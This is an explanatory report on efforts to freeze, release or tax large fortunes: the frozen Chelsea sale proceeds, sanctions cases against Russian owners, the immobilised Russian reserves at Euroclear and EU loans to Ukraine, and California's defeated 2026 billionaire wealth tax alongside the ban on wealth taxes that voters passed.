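Abramovich put Chelsea Football Club up for sale on March 2, 2022, and promised the net proceeds to victims of the war in Ukraine. Britain sanctioned him eight days later. The government then licensed the sale on condition that he had no access to the proceeds. The price was £2.5 billion, of which the buyers kept back £150 million to cover penalties for anything the club had done under his ownership. The other £2.35 billion went into a frozen Barclays account belonging to Fordstam, the company through which he had owned the club.

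The proceeds of Roman Abramovich's sale of Chelsea Football Club are still frozen. Abramovich wants the money to help war victims wherever they are, while the British government insists that it be spent in Ukraine. In December 2025 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, announced a license allowing Abramovich's company Fordstam to transfer more than £2.5 billion to a new foundation (Reeves, 2025). Fordstam did not make the transfer, and Abramovich let a 90-day deadline pass in March 2026. In October a minister said that the government was preparing for a possible legal case (UK Parliament, *Chelsea Football Club*, 2026). The following month another minister told the House of Lords that the government was "fully prepared to go to court" (Gallagher, *Chelsea sale funds earn £103m as government presses Abramovich*, 2026).

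A lawsuit would have to rest on the promise Abramovich made when he sold the club, since the sanctions give the government no claim to the money. The sum is also uncertain, because Fordstam's accounts still show £1.4 billion in loans from another of his companies, and Formosa Deportiva's *Worlds most profitable football business* reports doubts about whether he expects repayment before any donation. Repaying the loans would leave little more than £1 billion, though he would need another license to receive the repayment. Prosecutors in Jersey are also investigating whether the sale money is proceeds of crime, because they suspect corruption in the origins of his wealth. If they proved it, they might get the confiscation that sanctions law does not allow.

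The fund earned nearly £63 million in interest in the year to June 2023, £114 million the next year and £102.8 million the year after, about £280 million in all. Calcio e Finanza's *Roman Abramovich rivendica 150 milioni di sterline dalla vendita del Chelsea* (2026) reports that Fordstam's net assets rose by £77 million in the last of those years, which is what would remain of the interest after corporation tax at 25 percent. The buyers have until May 30, 2027 to justify what they keep of the £150 million. They can deduct £20 million in English fines from 2026 and a €10 million European fine, and must pay Fordstam the rest. Abramovich cannot spend any of this money, but if he came off the sanctions list while it was still there, he would be richer than on the day of the sale.

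### Owners in court

Some owners have challenged their listings and won. On April 10, 2024, the EU's General Court annulled the listings of Aven and Fridman for the period from February 2022 to March 2023. The Council, which represents the member governments, had listed them for supporting Russian decision-makers and policies that threatened Ukraine. The judges accepted that the Council's evidence might show some closeness to Putin or his circle, but found that it did not show that either man had supported the war or given material help to those responsible for it.

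The ruling did not free their assets, because it did not cover the Council's renewal of the listings in March 2023. In June 2023 the EU also widened its criteria so that it could list leading businesspeople operating in Russia without showing that they supported the war. In 2024 Fridman brought a claim against Luxembourg for about $16 billion under the kind of investment treaty that the oil companies had used.

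The British courts have considered whether a listing can harm its target too much for what it achieves. Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen and longtime business partner of Abramovich, had been a director of Evraz, a steel company with large operations in Russia. Britain listed him in March 2022. He argued that he had no influence over the Russian government and that the freeze had wrecked his family's life to no purpose. In July 2025 the Supreme Court ruled against him by four to one. The majority thought that ministers were better placed than judges to assess what sanctions achieve, and that one listing could be justified as part of a larger campaign even if it changed nothing by itself. It also accepted that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work. Lord Leggatt, who dissented, thought the government's reasons for listing Shvidler were too weak to justify taking away a citizen's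 freedom to use his own property.

The court also upheld the detention in London of the *Phi*, a yacht whose Russian owner was not under sanctions. British judges are therefore unlikely to stop a freeze once a minister has given a plausible reason for it. The EU's judges examine the evidence more closely, but if they annul a listing, the Council can list the person again on new grounds.

An owner may have more success through politicians. EU listings lapse unless every member state agrees to renew them, normally every six months. In March 2025 the EU dropped several names, including the fertilizer billionaire Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor, after Hungary threatened to block the renewal of the whole list.

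### How frozen assets are released

Article 5 of Regulation 269/2014 lets a member state release frozen assets to pay a creditor if an arbitration tribunal upheld the claim before the owner was put on the sanctions list, or if a court in the EU upheld it at any time. The money may go only toward that claim, the creditor may not be on the list, and the payment must not violate public policy.

The conditions do not exclude debts that arose from a seizure in Russia. Suppose a Russian court takes €100 million from a European bank and gives it to a sanctioned Russian whose shares are frozen in Europe. The bank can sue him in its home country, win, and collect from the shares. The Russian ends up with €100 million in Russia in exchange for shares he could not use, and the bank has in effect moved €100 million out of Russia.

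Something similar happened at Euroclear, the Brussels depository. In 2024 Russia's own depository took $3 billion that Euroclear's customers held in Russia and used it to compensate Russian investors. In April 2025, with Belgium's permission, Euroclear paid its customers the same amount out of private Russian investors' cash that the EU had frozen. Kyiv Independent's *The EU loophole Russia is using to free its oligarchs from sanctions*, which relays an investigation by the Belgian outlet Apache, treats this as a use of Article 5. Euroclear cited only the regulation as a whole, and the likelier basis is an exception that the EU added in December 2024 for depositories that had lost money in Russia.

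Rasperia, a Russian holding company, owns 24.1 percent of Strabag, an Austrian construction group. The EU froze the stake in 2022 because it linked Rasperia to the sanctioned metals magnate Oleg Deripaska. Raiffeisen Bank International, an Austrian bank, had billions in profits that it could not take out of Russia. In 2023 it planned to have its Russian subsidiary buy the stake for €1.5 billion and transfer it to the parent bank in Vienna, but it dropped the plan in May 2024 because of the sanctions risk.

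Rasperia then sued in Kaliningrad over the Strabag dividends and other money it could not collect. Strabag had nothing in Russia to seize, so the court made Raiffeisen's subsidiary pay. It reasoned that one of Strabag's main shareholders owns a regional bank that holds 25 percent of Raiffeisen. Austria asked the EU for an exemption that would give Raiffeisen the frozen shares, but other member states blocked it in October 2025.

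Raiffeisen instead sued Rasperia in Vienna under Article 11a, which the EU introduced in 2024 so that European companies could claim at home for damage caused by such Russian lawsuits. Vindobona's *Landmark 3.15-Billion Lawsuit* reports that it was the first company to use the article. In the summer of 2026 the Kaliningrad court allowed Raiffeisen to sue abroad for up to €2.85 billion. Rasperia did not answer the Vienna claim, as trend.at's *Strabag-Aktionär verzichtet auf Beantwortung von RBI-Klage* (2026) reported, and on September 22 the Vienna court awarded Raiffeisen €3.15 billion by default. Rasperia did not appeal, and the judgment became final on October 22.

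Days later Rasperia collected again in Russia. It took the €300 million by which the Vienna award exceeded the Russian court's limit, and another €42 million, according to finanzen.at's *RBI-Aktie stärker* (2026).

| Payment | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| First Kaliningrad judgment, in force April 2025 | €2,044 million | Rasperia |
| Second Kaliningrad judgment, in force March 2026 | €339 million | Rasperia |
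| Further debit in Russia, October–November 2026 | €342 million | Rasperia |
| Vienna judgment, final October 2026, not yet collected | €3,150 million | Raiffeisen |

The three Russian payments total about €2.7 billion. If Raiffeisen collects in Austria, the result will be much like the swap it abandoned in 2024, but at a higher price. No evidence has emerged that the two sides agreed on this, but both stood to gain from it. Max Hammer of BankTrack, which campaigns against harmful bank lending, told the Kyiv Independent that this outcome would show oligarchs a sure way around European sanctions. Raiffeisen says that settling the dispute quickly will help it leave Russia.

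Raiffeisen applied for the release of the assets on November 26, and Austria's financial regulator has six months to decide, according to trend.at's *RBI treibt Freigabe des Strabag-Anteils von Rasperia voran* (2026). The finance ministry will decide separately about the cash. Realtid's *Storbank jagar 3,15 miljarder euro i frysta ryska aktier* estimates that the shares alone are worth about €2.9 billion. The Insider's *Суд в Вене окончательно разрешил Raiffeisen забрать активы бывшей компании Дерипаски* reports that Raiffeisen's chief executive, Michael Höllerer, said the money would probably go into the bank's business, acquisitions and payments to shareholders.

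## The freeze on Russia's central bank reserves

The private fortunes EU governments froze are small compared with the Russian state money the EU blocked. On February 28, 2022, the day it listed Aven and Fridman, the EU barred Russia's central bank from using the reserves it kept there. The United States, Britain and other allies took similar steps at about the same time. Fakti.bg's *“Euroclear”: Russian assets affect confidence in the EU* puts the worldwide total at about €300 billion, though other reports give the same figure in dollars, which would be about a tenth less. Nearly five years later, the EU has spent some of the income from the reserves it blocked but still hasn't decided what to do with the reserves.

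### How a central bank loses the use of its money

A central bank keeps reserves so that the country can pay for imports and foreign debts and support its currency in a crisis. Apart from gold, reserves are mostly claims on foreign governments and banks. If the Bank of Russia buys €1 billion of French government bonds, it gets an entry in a custodian's books. To sell the bonds, it tells the custodian to move the entry to the buyer, and the euros it receives are another entry at a bank. Each of these institutions obeys the government of the country where it operates. After the EU banned transactions with the Bank of Russia's reserves, custodians stopped carrying out the central bank's instructions, so it could no longer sell the bonds or collect the money.

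Freezing the reserves was easier than freezing the assets of businessmen, who can pass them to relatives or trusts, because a central bank holds its reserves in its own name. Russia had prepared for trouble with Washington by selling most of its dollar holdings after American sanctions in 2018. By its own figures, it began 2022 with 34 percent of its reserves in euros, 22 percent in gold, 17 percent in Chinese yuan and 11 percent in dollars. Spreading the money over several currencies gave little protection when the governments behind the euro, dollar, pound and yen acted together. Russia could still use its yuan and its gold, which was held in the country.

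The ruble fell sharply, and the Bank of Russia more than doubled its interest rate to 20 percent and restricted transfers abroad. But Russia was still selling oil and gas, and in 2022 it earned over $200 billion more abroad than it spent there. The freeze covered only money Russia had already saved, so it could keep paying for the war with new income.

### Euroclear and the money that piled up

Euroclear is a central securities depository, which records who owns bonds and shares and exchanges them for cash when investors trade. An American bank founded it in Brussels in 1968. Banks and governments worldwide hold securities through it, and Russia holds most of the euro bonds in its reserves there. Euroclear held €204 billion of Russian state assets in September 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament*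 (2026). Fakti.bg gives €185 billion, a figure already common in 2025. The higher number may include other sanctioned Russian holdings.

Most of these assets are now cash. When a bond matures, the government that issued it pays Euroclear, which would normally pass the money on to the owner. Because Euroclear is barred from paying the Bank of Russia, it keeps the cash on its books and invests it at short-term interest rates. Under its terms, customers earn no interest on cash left in their accounts. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports earnings of €3.6 billion, 6 percent less than in the same period of 2025. If that covers nine months, as the date of the report suggests, the return is about 2.4 percent a year.

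In 2024 the EU decided that the earnings on the Bank of Russia's frozen money did not belong to Russia. It ordered depositories to hand over 99.7 percent of the net profit they had made on the money since February 15 of that year. Euroclear kept its earlier profits as a reserve against lawsuits.

The EU argues that Russia never had a right to the interest. The bonds Russia held paid what they had promised, its contract with Euroclear gives it no return on idle cash, and Euroclear invested the cash itself. On this view, Euroclear would owe Russia only the principal if the freeze ended. The Russian side can answer that the cash is idle only because of the freeze, since a central bank whose bond matures normally buys another one and collects the interest. It can add that someone who wrongly withholds another person's money should not keep what he earns with it. Russia's claim to compensation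 for the lost interest is therefore much weaker if the freeze was lawful.

Abramovich's frozen money from Chelsea, by contrast, earns interest for the company that owns it. The EU had received €8 billion from the Russian reserves by November 2026, according to a Commission official quoted by Fakti.bg. The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45 billion Ukraine loan for 2027 amid war demands* (2026) counts only €3.8 billion of such money in the EU's aid to Ukraine. The difference probably went toward repaying loans Ukraine had already received.

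### Whether governments may confiscate the reserves

Opponents of confiscation rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that protected Mexico in an American court after it took the oil fields. A 2004 UN convention, which has not entered into force but which lawyers often treat as a guide, normally protects central bank reserves from creditors. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Germany kept its immunity in Italian lawsuits over Nazi war crimes, so even a very serious wrong does not remove the protection. Immunity also has a practical purpose, because countries that distrust each other can keep money in each other's banks only if they won't lose it in a quarrel. Camer.be's *Russie* (2026) adds that states friendly to Europe would also study the precedent set by confiscation.

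Supporters reply that immunity protects a state only against foreign courts, so a government or parliament could take the money by decree or statute. This reading fits the wording of the 2004 convention. But it would oddly let a minister transfer the money to Ukraine without a trial, even though a judge could not award it after one.

The other argument for confiscation is that it would be a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that responds to another state's breach of the law. If one country stops honoring a trade treaty, for example, its partner may suspend its own duties under the treaty until the first country complies. Under the conditions that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, aim to make the other state obey the law again, have effects that are reversible as far as possible, and stop when the other state complies.

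A freeze meets these conditions fairly easily, because the allies can lift it. Confiscation is harder to defend, because once the money was spent, Russia could not get it back by changing its behavior. Germany or Belgium would also be responding to an attack on another state, and the Commission left open whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures at all.

A group of international lawyers that included Dapo Akande, Harold Koh and Philippe Sands argued in 2024 that states holding Russia's reserves could lawfully transfer them to Ukraine. They reasoned that aggression wrongs every state and that Russia already owes Ukraine compensation. The UN General Assembly recognized that duty in November 2022, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. If governments subtracted the transferred money from what Russia owes, Russia would lose nothing it was entitled to keep. Proportionality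 is not much of a problem either, since the Kyiv Independent puts the estimated cost of rebuilding Ukraine at almost three times the value of the Russian assets at Euroclear.

The argument is weakest on reversibility, because no judgment binding on Russia has yet set the amount it owes. The United States confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money in 2003, but it was at war with Iraq. In 2024 Congress authorized the president to confiscate Russian state assets in the United States, probably about $5 billion, but neither President Biden nor President Trump had done so by the end of 2025.

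### Lending against the money

European governments have looked for ways to use the reserves while leaving Russia's title alone.

| Loan to Ukraine | Amount | Source of the money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 loans, agreed in 2024 | About €45 billion | The lenders, whom the earnings on the reserves repay | €35 billion paid out by January 2026 |
| Reparations loan, proposed in December 2025 | €165 billion | Russian cash at Euroclear and other institutions | Leaders could not agree |
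| Ukraine Support Loan for 2026 and 2027 | €90 billion | EU borrowing | The EU is paying it out |
| Additional loan for 2027, proposed in November 2026 | Up to €45 billion | EU borrowing | 24 of 27 governments support it |

The G7 loans immediately gave Ukraine money that the reserves would take many years to earn. The EU's share is €18.1 billion, according to *Commission delivers a further €1 billion to Ukraine*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Report.az's *EU Commission plans to keep Russian assets frozen* (2026), which relays Russian media, gives 2042 as the final repayment date and about €70 billion as the total with interest. At €4 billion a year, the earnings would cover that in about seventeen and a half years. The lenders therefore have a financial interest in keeping the freeze until the loans are repaid, unless Russia pays in some other way.

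The EU has not set a minimum term of 35 years for the freeze, although Report.az also reported that a Commission spokesman had announced one. The figure seems to come from dividing €140 billion of possible repayments by €4 billion a year, and half of that €140 billion would repay loans that nobody has approved.

The reparations loan would have used the reserves directly. According to Euro2day's *Σχέδιο Κομισιόν για δάνειο 165 δισ. στην Ουκρανία με χρήση ρωσικών assets*, Euroclear would have supplied €140 billion and banks elsewhere in the EU €25 billion. Euroclear would have lent its Russian cash to the EU, which would have lent it to Ukraine. Ukraine would have repaid the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could say that it was not confiscating the reserves. Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said in a statement published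 by the European Commission (2025) that the proposals complied with international law.

If Russia paid reparations, Ukraine would repay the EU, the EU would repay Euroclear, and Euroclear could pay Russia. If Russia never paid and the freeze continued, nobody would have to repay anything. The danger was that the freeze might end without reparations, for example because a court annulled it or a peace treaty ended it. Euroclear would then have owed Russia €140 billion at once and held only an EU promise to pay.

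The sum is more than a fifth of Belgium's yearly output. Belgium feared Russian retaliation against itself and Euroclear, and demanded financial guarantees from the other governments. Russian investors might also bring claims under Belgium's 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union. On December 12, 2025, the EU tried to reduce the danger by making the freeze indefinite, so that a single government could no longer end it by vetoing a renewal. Belgium still did not agree to the loan, and Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic also opposed it, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Russie rejette les réparations pour l'Ukraine* (2026). On December 18 and 19 the leaders decided that the EU would borrow €90 billion on the markets instead, and those three governments did not have to share the cost.

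Ukraine repays the principal of this loan, too, only if it receives reparations. When the Commission presented the legislation in January 2026, *Remarks by Commissioners Dombrovskis and Kos on the loan* cited the leaders' December agreement and stated that the EU "reserves its right to use the cash balances from immobilised Russian assets" for repayment. The Brussels Times' *€90bn EU loan for Ukraine splits funds between military aid and services* (2026) reports that any such use would have to comply with EU and international law. The clause therefore preserves any right the EU may have to use the balances, without settling whether confiscation is lawful.

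### The proposal of November 18, 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the €90 billion was no longer enough, and Ukraine faced a gap of about €70 billion for the following year. On November 18 the Commission proposed to lend up to €45 billion of that, with up to €25 billion for the military and €20 billion for the budget. The Commission again reserved the right to use the assets, in almost the same words as in January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). The November text mainly extends an existing claim to another loan, although the article presents the claim as new. The Commission also wants to let the assets' future earnings help repay both EU loans. The G7 loans would come first, so this money might not be available until the 2040s, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall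 in 2027* (2026).

The leaders discussed the proposal in Brussels on November 26 but did not adopt it. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, said that 24 governments supported it and that they would return to it in December. The loan can pass with 24 votes, but all 27 governments must approve the guarantee from the EU budget, as The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026) explains. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, made agreement harder by refusing to agree to the next seven-year budget unless every country joined the loan. Slovakia will stay out but has promised not to block it, according to UNN's *24 EU countries supported a new €45 billion loan to Ukraine* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Совет ЕС одобрил предоставление Украине 45 миллиардов евро* (2026) reported on November 25 that the governments had approved €45 billion for Ukraine. That money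 is the 2027 half of the older €90 billion loan.

On December 2, Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Russia would pay no reparations. If it never does, Ukraine will not have to repay the principal, and the EU will have to cover it from its own budget or the Russian reserves. Dombrovskis told the Kyiv Independent that he expects the final use of the assets to come up in peace talks. The United States may want to use them differently, as an American peace proposal of November 2025 would have put $100 billion of the reserves into US-led reconstruction projects and given the United States half the profits.

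### What the freeze has cost Euroclear

Euroclear's managers oppose using the principal. At a European Parliament hearing on November 19, 2026, Edwin De Pauw, a managing director, said that investors had "raised questions" about whether Europe protects property, and that scaring them away would make it more expensive to attract capital, the Kyiv Independent reported. Euroclear holds €46 trillion for its customers, so even a small loss of confidence could move a lot of money. The company has an obvious interest in opposing confiscation, and its own figures show no flight of customers so far, since its holdings have grown from about €38 trillion at the end of 2023. Rising share prices could hide some withdrawals, though, and customers who have accepted a freeze might react differently to confiscation.

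At the hearing Hugo Dixon, a commentator who campaigns for using the assets, proposed moving them from Euroclear to another European custodian. According to Camer.be, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, had told the newspaper Le Soir that such a move would bankrupt the company if its debts to Russia did not move too. Euroclear owes the Bank of Russia roughly as much as it holds for the bank. If the EU took the €204 billion and left the debt, Euroclear would owe that sum with almost nothing to pay it from. Dixon's draft includes a promise to reimburse Euroclear for any loss, but he told the Kyiv Independent that the EU could decide later how to fund this. De Pauw wants "enforceable and timely payment arrangements" before anyone moves the money.

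The Bank of Russia sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025, while EU leaders were still considering the reparations loan. On May 15, 2026, the Moscow Arbitration Court, a state commercial court, awarded the bank 18.2 trillion rubles, about $250 billion at the time. Euroclear lost its appeals on July 16 and October 22. It does not recognize the court's jurisdiction, and in June it sued the Bank of Russia in Belgium to block enforcement. Euroclear has so far set aside €162 million for Russian claims, according to Freedom Bunker. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian countermeasures cost it €233 million, about two-thirds of it in legal fees. That is about 6 percent of the €3.6 billion Euroclear earned on the Russian money, and it must hand over nearly all of those earnings.

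The Bank of Russia is now in much the same position as the Yukos shareholders, with a huge judgment against a debtor whose property is mostly in unfriendly countries. It can collect from whatever Euroclear's customers still have in Russia, which news reports in 2025 put at about €17 billion. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that it may also try courts in China, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates. It has also challenged the freeze in the EU's General Court.

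Other European companies have also been affected. According to UNN's *Russia demands more than 18 trillion rubles from Europe for frozen assets* (2026), the takeovers of Nestlé's and Auchan's Russian businesses came after the Moscow ruling, and the Russian subsidiaries of the banks UniCredit and Raiffeisen may be taken over next. Belgium's position has not changed, according to CNA's *EU proposes 45-billion-euro Ukraine loan for 2027* (2026).

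### Whether other central banks moved their reserves

If the freeze frightened other governments, they would probably hold fewer claims on Western institutions and more gold at home. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, compared with an average of about 470 tonnes a year between 2010 and 2021, according to the World Gold Council, an industry body. They bought about 860 tonnes in 2025. These totals include the Council's estimates of unreported purchases.

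Some of this looks like fear of sanctions. The economists Serkan Arslanalp, Barry Eichengreen and Chima Simpson-Bell found in 2023, using data from before and after the invasion, that central banks tend to hold a larger share of their reserves in gold when the countries that issue the main reserve currencies sanction their governments. China reported buying gold every month from November 2022 to April 2024. India brought about 100 tonnes of gold home from Britain in its 2023–24 financial year. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if the G7 confiscated Russia's reserves. The Saudi finance ministry denied the report.

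But the largest reported gold buyer in 2024 and 2025 was Poland, which belongs to the EU and has little reason to fear an EU freeze. Central banks also buy gold when they worry about inflation or war. The euro, in which the allies froze the most money, has stayed at about 20 percent of the world's currency reserves since 2021. The dollar's share has fallen by only a few percentage points, partly because of exchange rates. A full confiscation might have a larger effect, but governments that want to hold large reserves have few other currencies to choose from.

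Gold is safe from a foreign custodian only if its owner keeps it at home. Since 2018 the Bank of England has refused to hand over gold that Venezuela stores in its vaults, because of a dispute over who governs the country. The Bank of Russia valued the gold it keeps in Russia at about $130 billion in early 2022 and at more than $300 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the gain came from a rise in the gold price. The gain offset a large part of what the allies had frozen, although a government under sanctions has fewer buyers for gold than it would have for bonds.

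## California's 2026 vote on a billionaire wealth tax

Most of the owners described so far had to defend their wealth after a state had already moved against it, but California's billionaires had a year's warning. In October 2025 a healthcare workers' union proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on their fortunes, and on November 3, 2026, voters rejected it as Proposition 40. They also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which billionaires had paid to put on the ballot. It bars the state from taxing financial assets in future, which gives the owners more legal protection than they had before the contest.

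### What the tax covered

The union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, wanted to replace federal money that Congress had cut from Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Healthcare would have received 90 percent of the proceeds, and education and food assistance the rest. Under the rules in the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the tax applied to anyone worth over $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026, and was based on the value of their worldwide assets on December 31 of that year. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to 5 percent at $1.1 billion, and from there the 5 percent applied to the whole fortune, including the first billion.

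The measure left out directly held real estate, most pensions and retirement accounts, and belongings kept outside the state for most of 2026. To limit avoidance, it counted large gifts made after October 15, 2025 as the giver's property and let the tax board ignore any transaction made largely to avoid the tax.

The measure used a formula to value unlisted companies, because their shares have no market price. It presumed that such a company was worth its book value plus 7.5 times its average yearly profit, and no less than the price in a recent funding round. A company with a book value of $2 billion and average yearly profits of $400 million would have been valued at $5 billion. The measure also presumed that an owner's share of the company was at least as large as his share of the votes. A founder with 10 percent of that company's shares but 40 percent of the votes would have been taxed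 on $2 billion instead of $500 million, unless he had strong evidence that this was too high.

### The bill on $20 billion in shares

A founder whose whole fortune was $20 billion in listed shares would have owed $1 billion in 2027, even if she had never sold any shares or received any income from them. She could have paid in five yearly installments of $200 million, with a charge of 7.5 percent on the unpaid balance from the second year on. If the charge applied to the balance before each payment, it would have added $150 million, for a total bill of $1.15 billion. The measure let some owners postpone the tax until they took money out of their assets, but only if they owed more tax than all their listed shares were worth, so she would not have qualified.

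Selling shares to pay the levy would have cost her more than the levy itself. If she had paid almost nothing for them, federal and California taxes would have taken about 37 percent of the sale price, so she would have needed to sell about $1.59 billion of shares to keep $1 billion. According to the measure's findings, billionaires' wealth has grown by an average of 7 percent a year since the 1980s, or $1.4 billion a year on a fortune of this size. At that rate she would have been back above $20 billion in a little over a year. She could also have borrowed against her shares instead of selling any.

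The levy was far milder than Japan's in 1946, but a founder might still fear losing control of a company by having to sell shares to pay it. Mark Zuckerberg said he would stay in California for eight years, and he arranged for Meta to help him pay without reducing his ownership stake, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

### Moving out before New Year's Day

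A citizens' initiative has to be public for months before the vote, so it could not take owners by surprise as Japan's levy did. The union's representatives filed theirs on October 22, 2025, ten weeks before the residence date, according to Ballotpedia's *California One-Time Wealth Tax for State-Funded Health Care Programs Initiative*. The drafters backdated the rule on gifts to a week before the filing but did not backdate the rule on residence, probably because a levy for the 2026 tax year on people who had left in 2025 would have been very hard to defend in court.

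The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, expected a lawsuit over the chosen date and thought the outcome uncertain. If the courts had rejected the date, the measure would have required them to replace it with the earliest later date the law allowed, giving more people time to leave.

Some of the richest left in those ten weeks. A Stanford University study, reported by CBS News, estimated that billionaires who had already left, including the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page and the investor Peter Thiel, took about $540 billion out of reach of the tax, or 30 percent of the state's billionaire wealth. The share is so large because a few people own much of the total. The union's campaign put Brin's fortune alone at nearly $300 billion, which would be more than half of the $540 billion if the study valued it similarly.

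Leaving California is much easier than leaving Sweden was in the 1970s. A Californian can move to Texas or Nevada without anyone's permission and keep the same passport, bank and company. The state can dispute whether someone has really moved, because it considers where a person's home is as well as the address on their tax return. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed Proposition 40 but said he would support a national minimum tax on billionaires. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a national tax would be much harder to escape, though a federal tax on wealth itself might be unconstitutional.

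### How much the tax would have raised

The two sides gave voters very different estimates, and the state's own budget analysts gave only a range.

| Source | One-time revenue | Later loss of income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | About $100 billion | None given in their ballot argument |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of billions | Possibly up to $1 billion a year |
| Stanford economists, as opponents and the press cited them | About $30 billion | $25 billion in total |

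The supporters' estimate of $100 billion is 5 percent of the $2 trillion that California's billionaires were thought to own. The measure cites research by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, and the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz backed the tax in an open letter. They pointed out that venture funding in California had increased since the union proposed it. But the $100 billion estimate makes no allowance for departures. If $540 billion was 30 percent of the total, about $1.26 trillion remained, and 5 percent of that is $63 billion. A figure as low as $30 billion requires a good deal of further avoidance, or much lower valuations, among the people who stayed, so voters had reason to doubt both estimates.

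The loss of income tax depends on whether the people who left stay away. According to the open letter, billionaires paid California income tax equal to 1.6 percent of the $1.4 trillion they gained between 2019 and 2025. That is about $22 billion, or $3 billion to $4 billion a year. If departing billionaires took 30 percent of that revenue with them, the state would lose about $1 billion a year, close to the upper limit in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026). A permanent loss of $1 billion a year is worth $25 billion today at a discount rate of 4 percent. The opponents' figure of $25 billion is possible, but only if nobody comes back and no new billionaires take their place. Even then, a levy that raised $30 billion would have left the state slightly ahead.

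Billionaires who left California before the vote may have cost the state money even though the tax failed. A critic quoted by Ballotpedia (2026) warned of this months before the election.

### The counter-measure

California lets competing initiatives appear on the same ballot, and if two conflicting initiatives pass, the one with more votes wins. The billionaires could therefore stop the tax either by persuading a majority to reject Proposition 40 or by winning more votes for a measure that canceled it. They backed two such measures. One of them, Proposition 41, which they presented as a check on wasteful spending, failed.

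Proposition 42, by contrast, survived. GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text* reproduces its wording, which forbids any new state tax on the ownership of "personal property". That includes shares, business interests, digital assets and intellectual property, the forms in which an AI would most likely hold wealth. The measure also forbids taxes based on where someone lived before the tax took effect, though the legislature can still backdate a tax by up to a year in a declared emergency. Taxes that existed before 2026 can continue, and so can taxes on income and land. The ban does not bind the federal government or stop a court from confiscating the proceeds of a crime.

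The campaign presented Proposition 42, formally the Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act, as protection for ordinary people's savings. Opponents of the billionaire tax, Proposition 40, warned that the legislature could extend it to everyone. The warning was weak because legislators could have amended the tax only by a two-thirds vote and only to further its stated purpose of taxing billionaires. The only retirement accounts it taxed were certain tax-free accounts worth more than $10 million that belonged to billionaires.

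### The result

Backus (2026) reported in *California Prop 40 results* that 55.6 percent of votes were against Proposition 40 with about 60 percent of ballots counted. The gap narrowed as counties processed mail ballots, and AP called the race on November 9. The most precise later count, in La Nación's *Críticas a Newsom antes de dejar la gobernación de California*, is 52.8 percent against and 47.2 percent in favor. The state had not certified the result by early December.

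The vote on Proposition 42 was closer. When AP projected on November 13 that it would pass, it led by 2.6 percentage points with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026).

### What the campaign cost

Building a Better California, the main committee against the tax, raised more than $333 million. La Nación cites CalMatters totals of $378.4 million against the tax and $33.5 million for it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026) reports that more than half a billion dollars was spent against Proposition 40 and for the two counter-measures. The totals probably differ because the newspapers include different committees. Brin had contributed $102 million by election week, and more than $130 million according to filings up to November 17. Eric Schmidt,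 Google's former chief executive, and the venture capitalist John Doerr each gave over $40 million.

These sums were very large for a political campaign but small for the donors. The $378 million was about 0.4 percent of the $100 billion that supporters hoped to raise, and 1.3 percent of the lower estimate. Even on the lower estimate, the campaign was worth its cost to billionaires as a group if it reduced the chance of the tax passing by slightly more than one percentage point. Brin would have owed almost $15 billion if he had still counted as a resident, more than a hundred times what he gave. If his move was valid, he would have owed nothing, but the state would have had ten years to bill people it thought had underpaid.

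Billionaires disagreed about the tax. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News he did not mind paying, although the tax on his roughly $200 billion fortune would have come to about $10 billion.

### Whether money decided the vote

Opponents outspent supporters by about eleven to one, and support for the tax faded during the advertising campaign. Tia Orr, who runs the service employees' union in California, told the Los Angeles Times that the ads even reduced support for Proposition 3, which made an existing tax on high incomes permanent. Unions had expected that measure to pass easily but ended up spending about $88 million on it.

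But the opposition also had advantages that its money may not have bought. Newsom and the candidates of both parties to succeed him fought the tax. After the union offered in June to cut the rate from 5 to 2 percent, Newsom's office still called the proposal fundamentally flawed. The teachers' union, the state medical association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates also opposed it, partly because they worried about who would receive the money and whether income tax revenue would fall. Lorena Gonzalez, the head of the state labor federation, said these groups made the measure harder to pass than billionaires alone would have, according to an AP report carried by WFTV. Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, blamed Newsom for the defeat and accused him of trying not to offend rich donors. Khanna offered no proof, but if he is right, money influenced the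 governor's position as well as the advertising.

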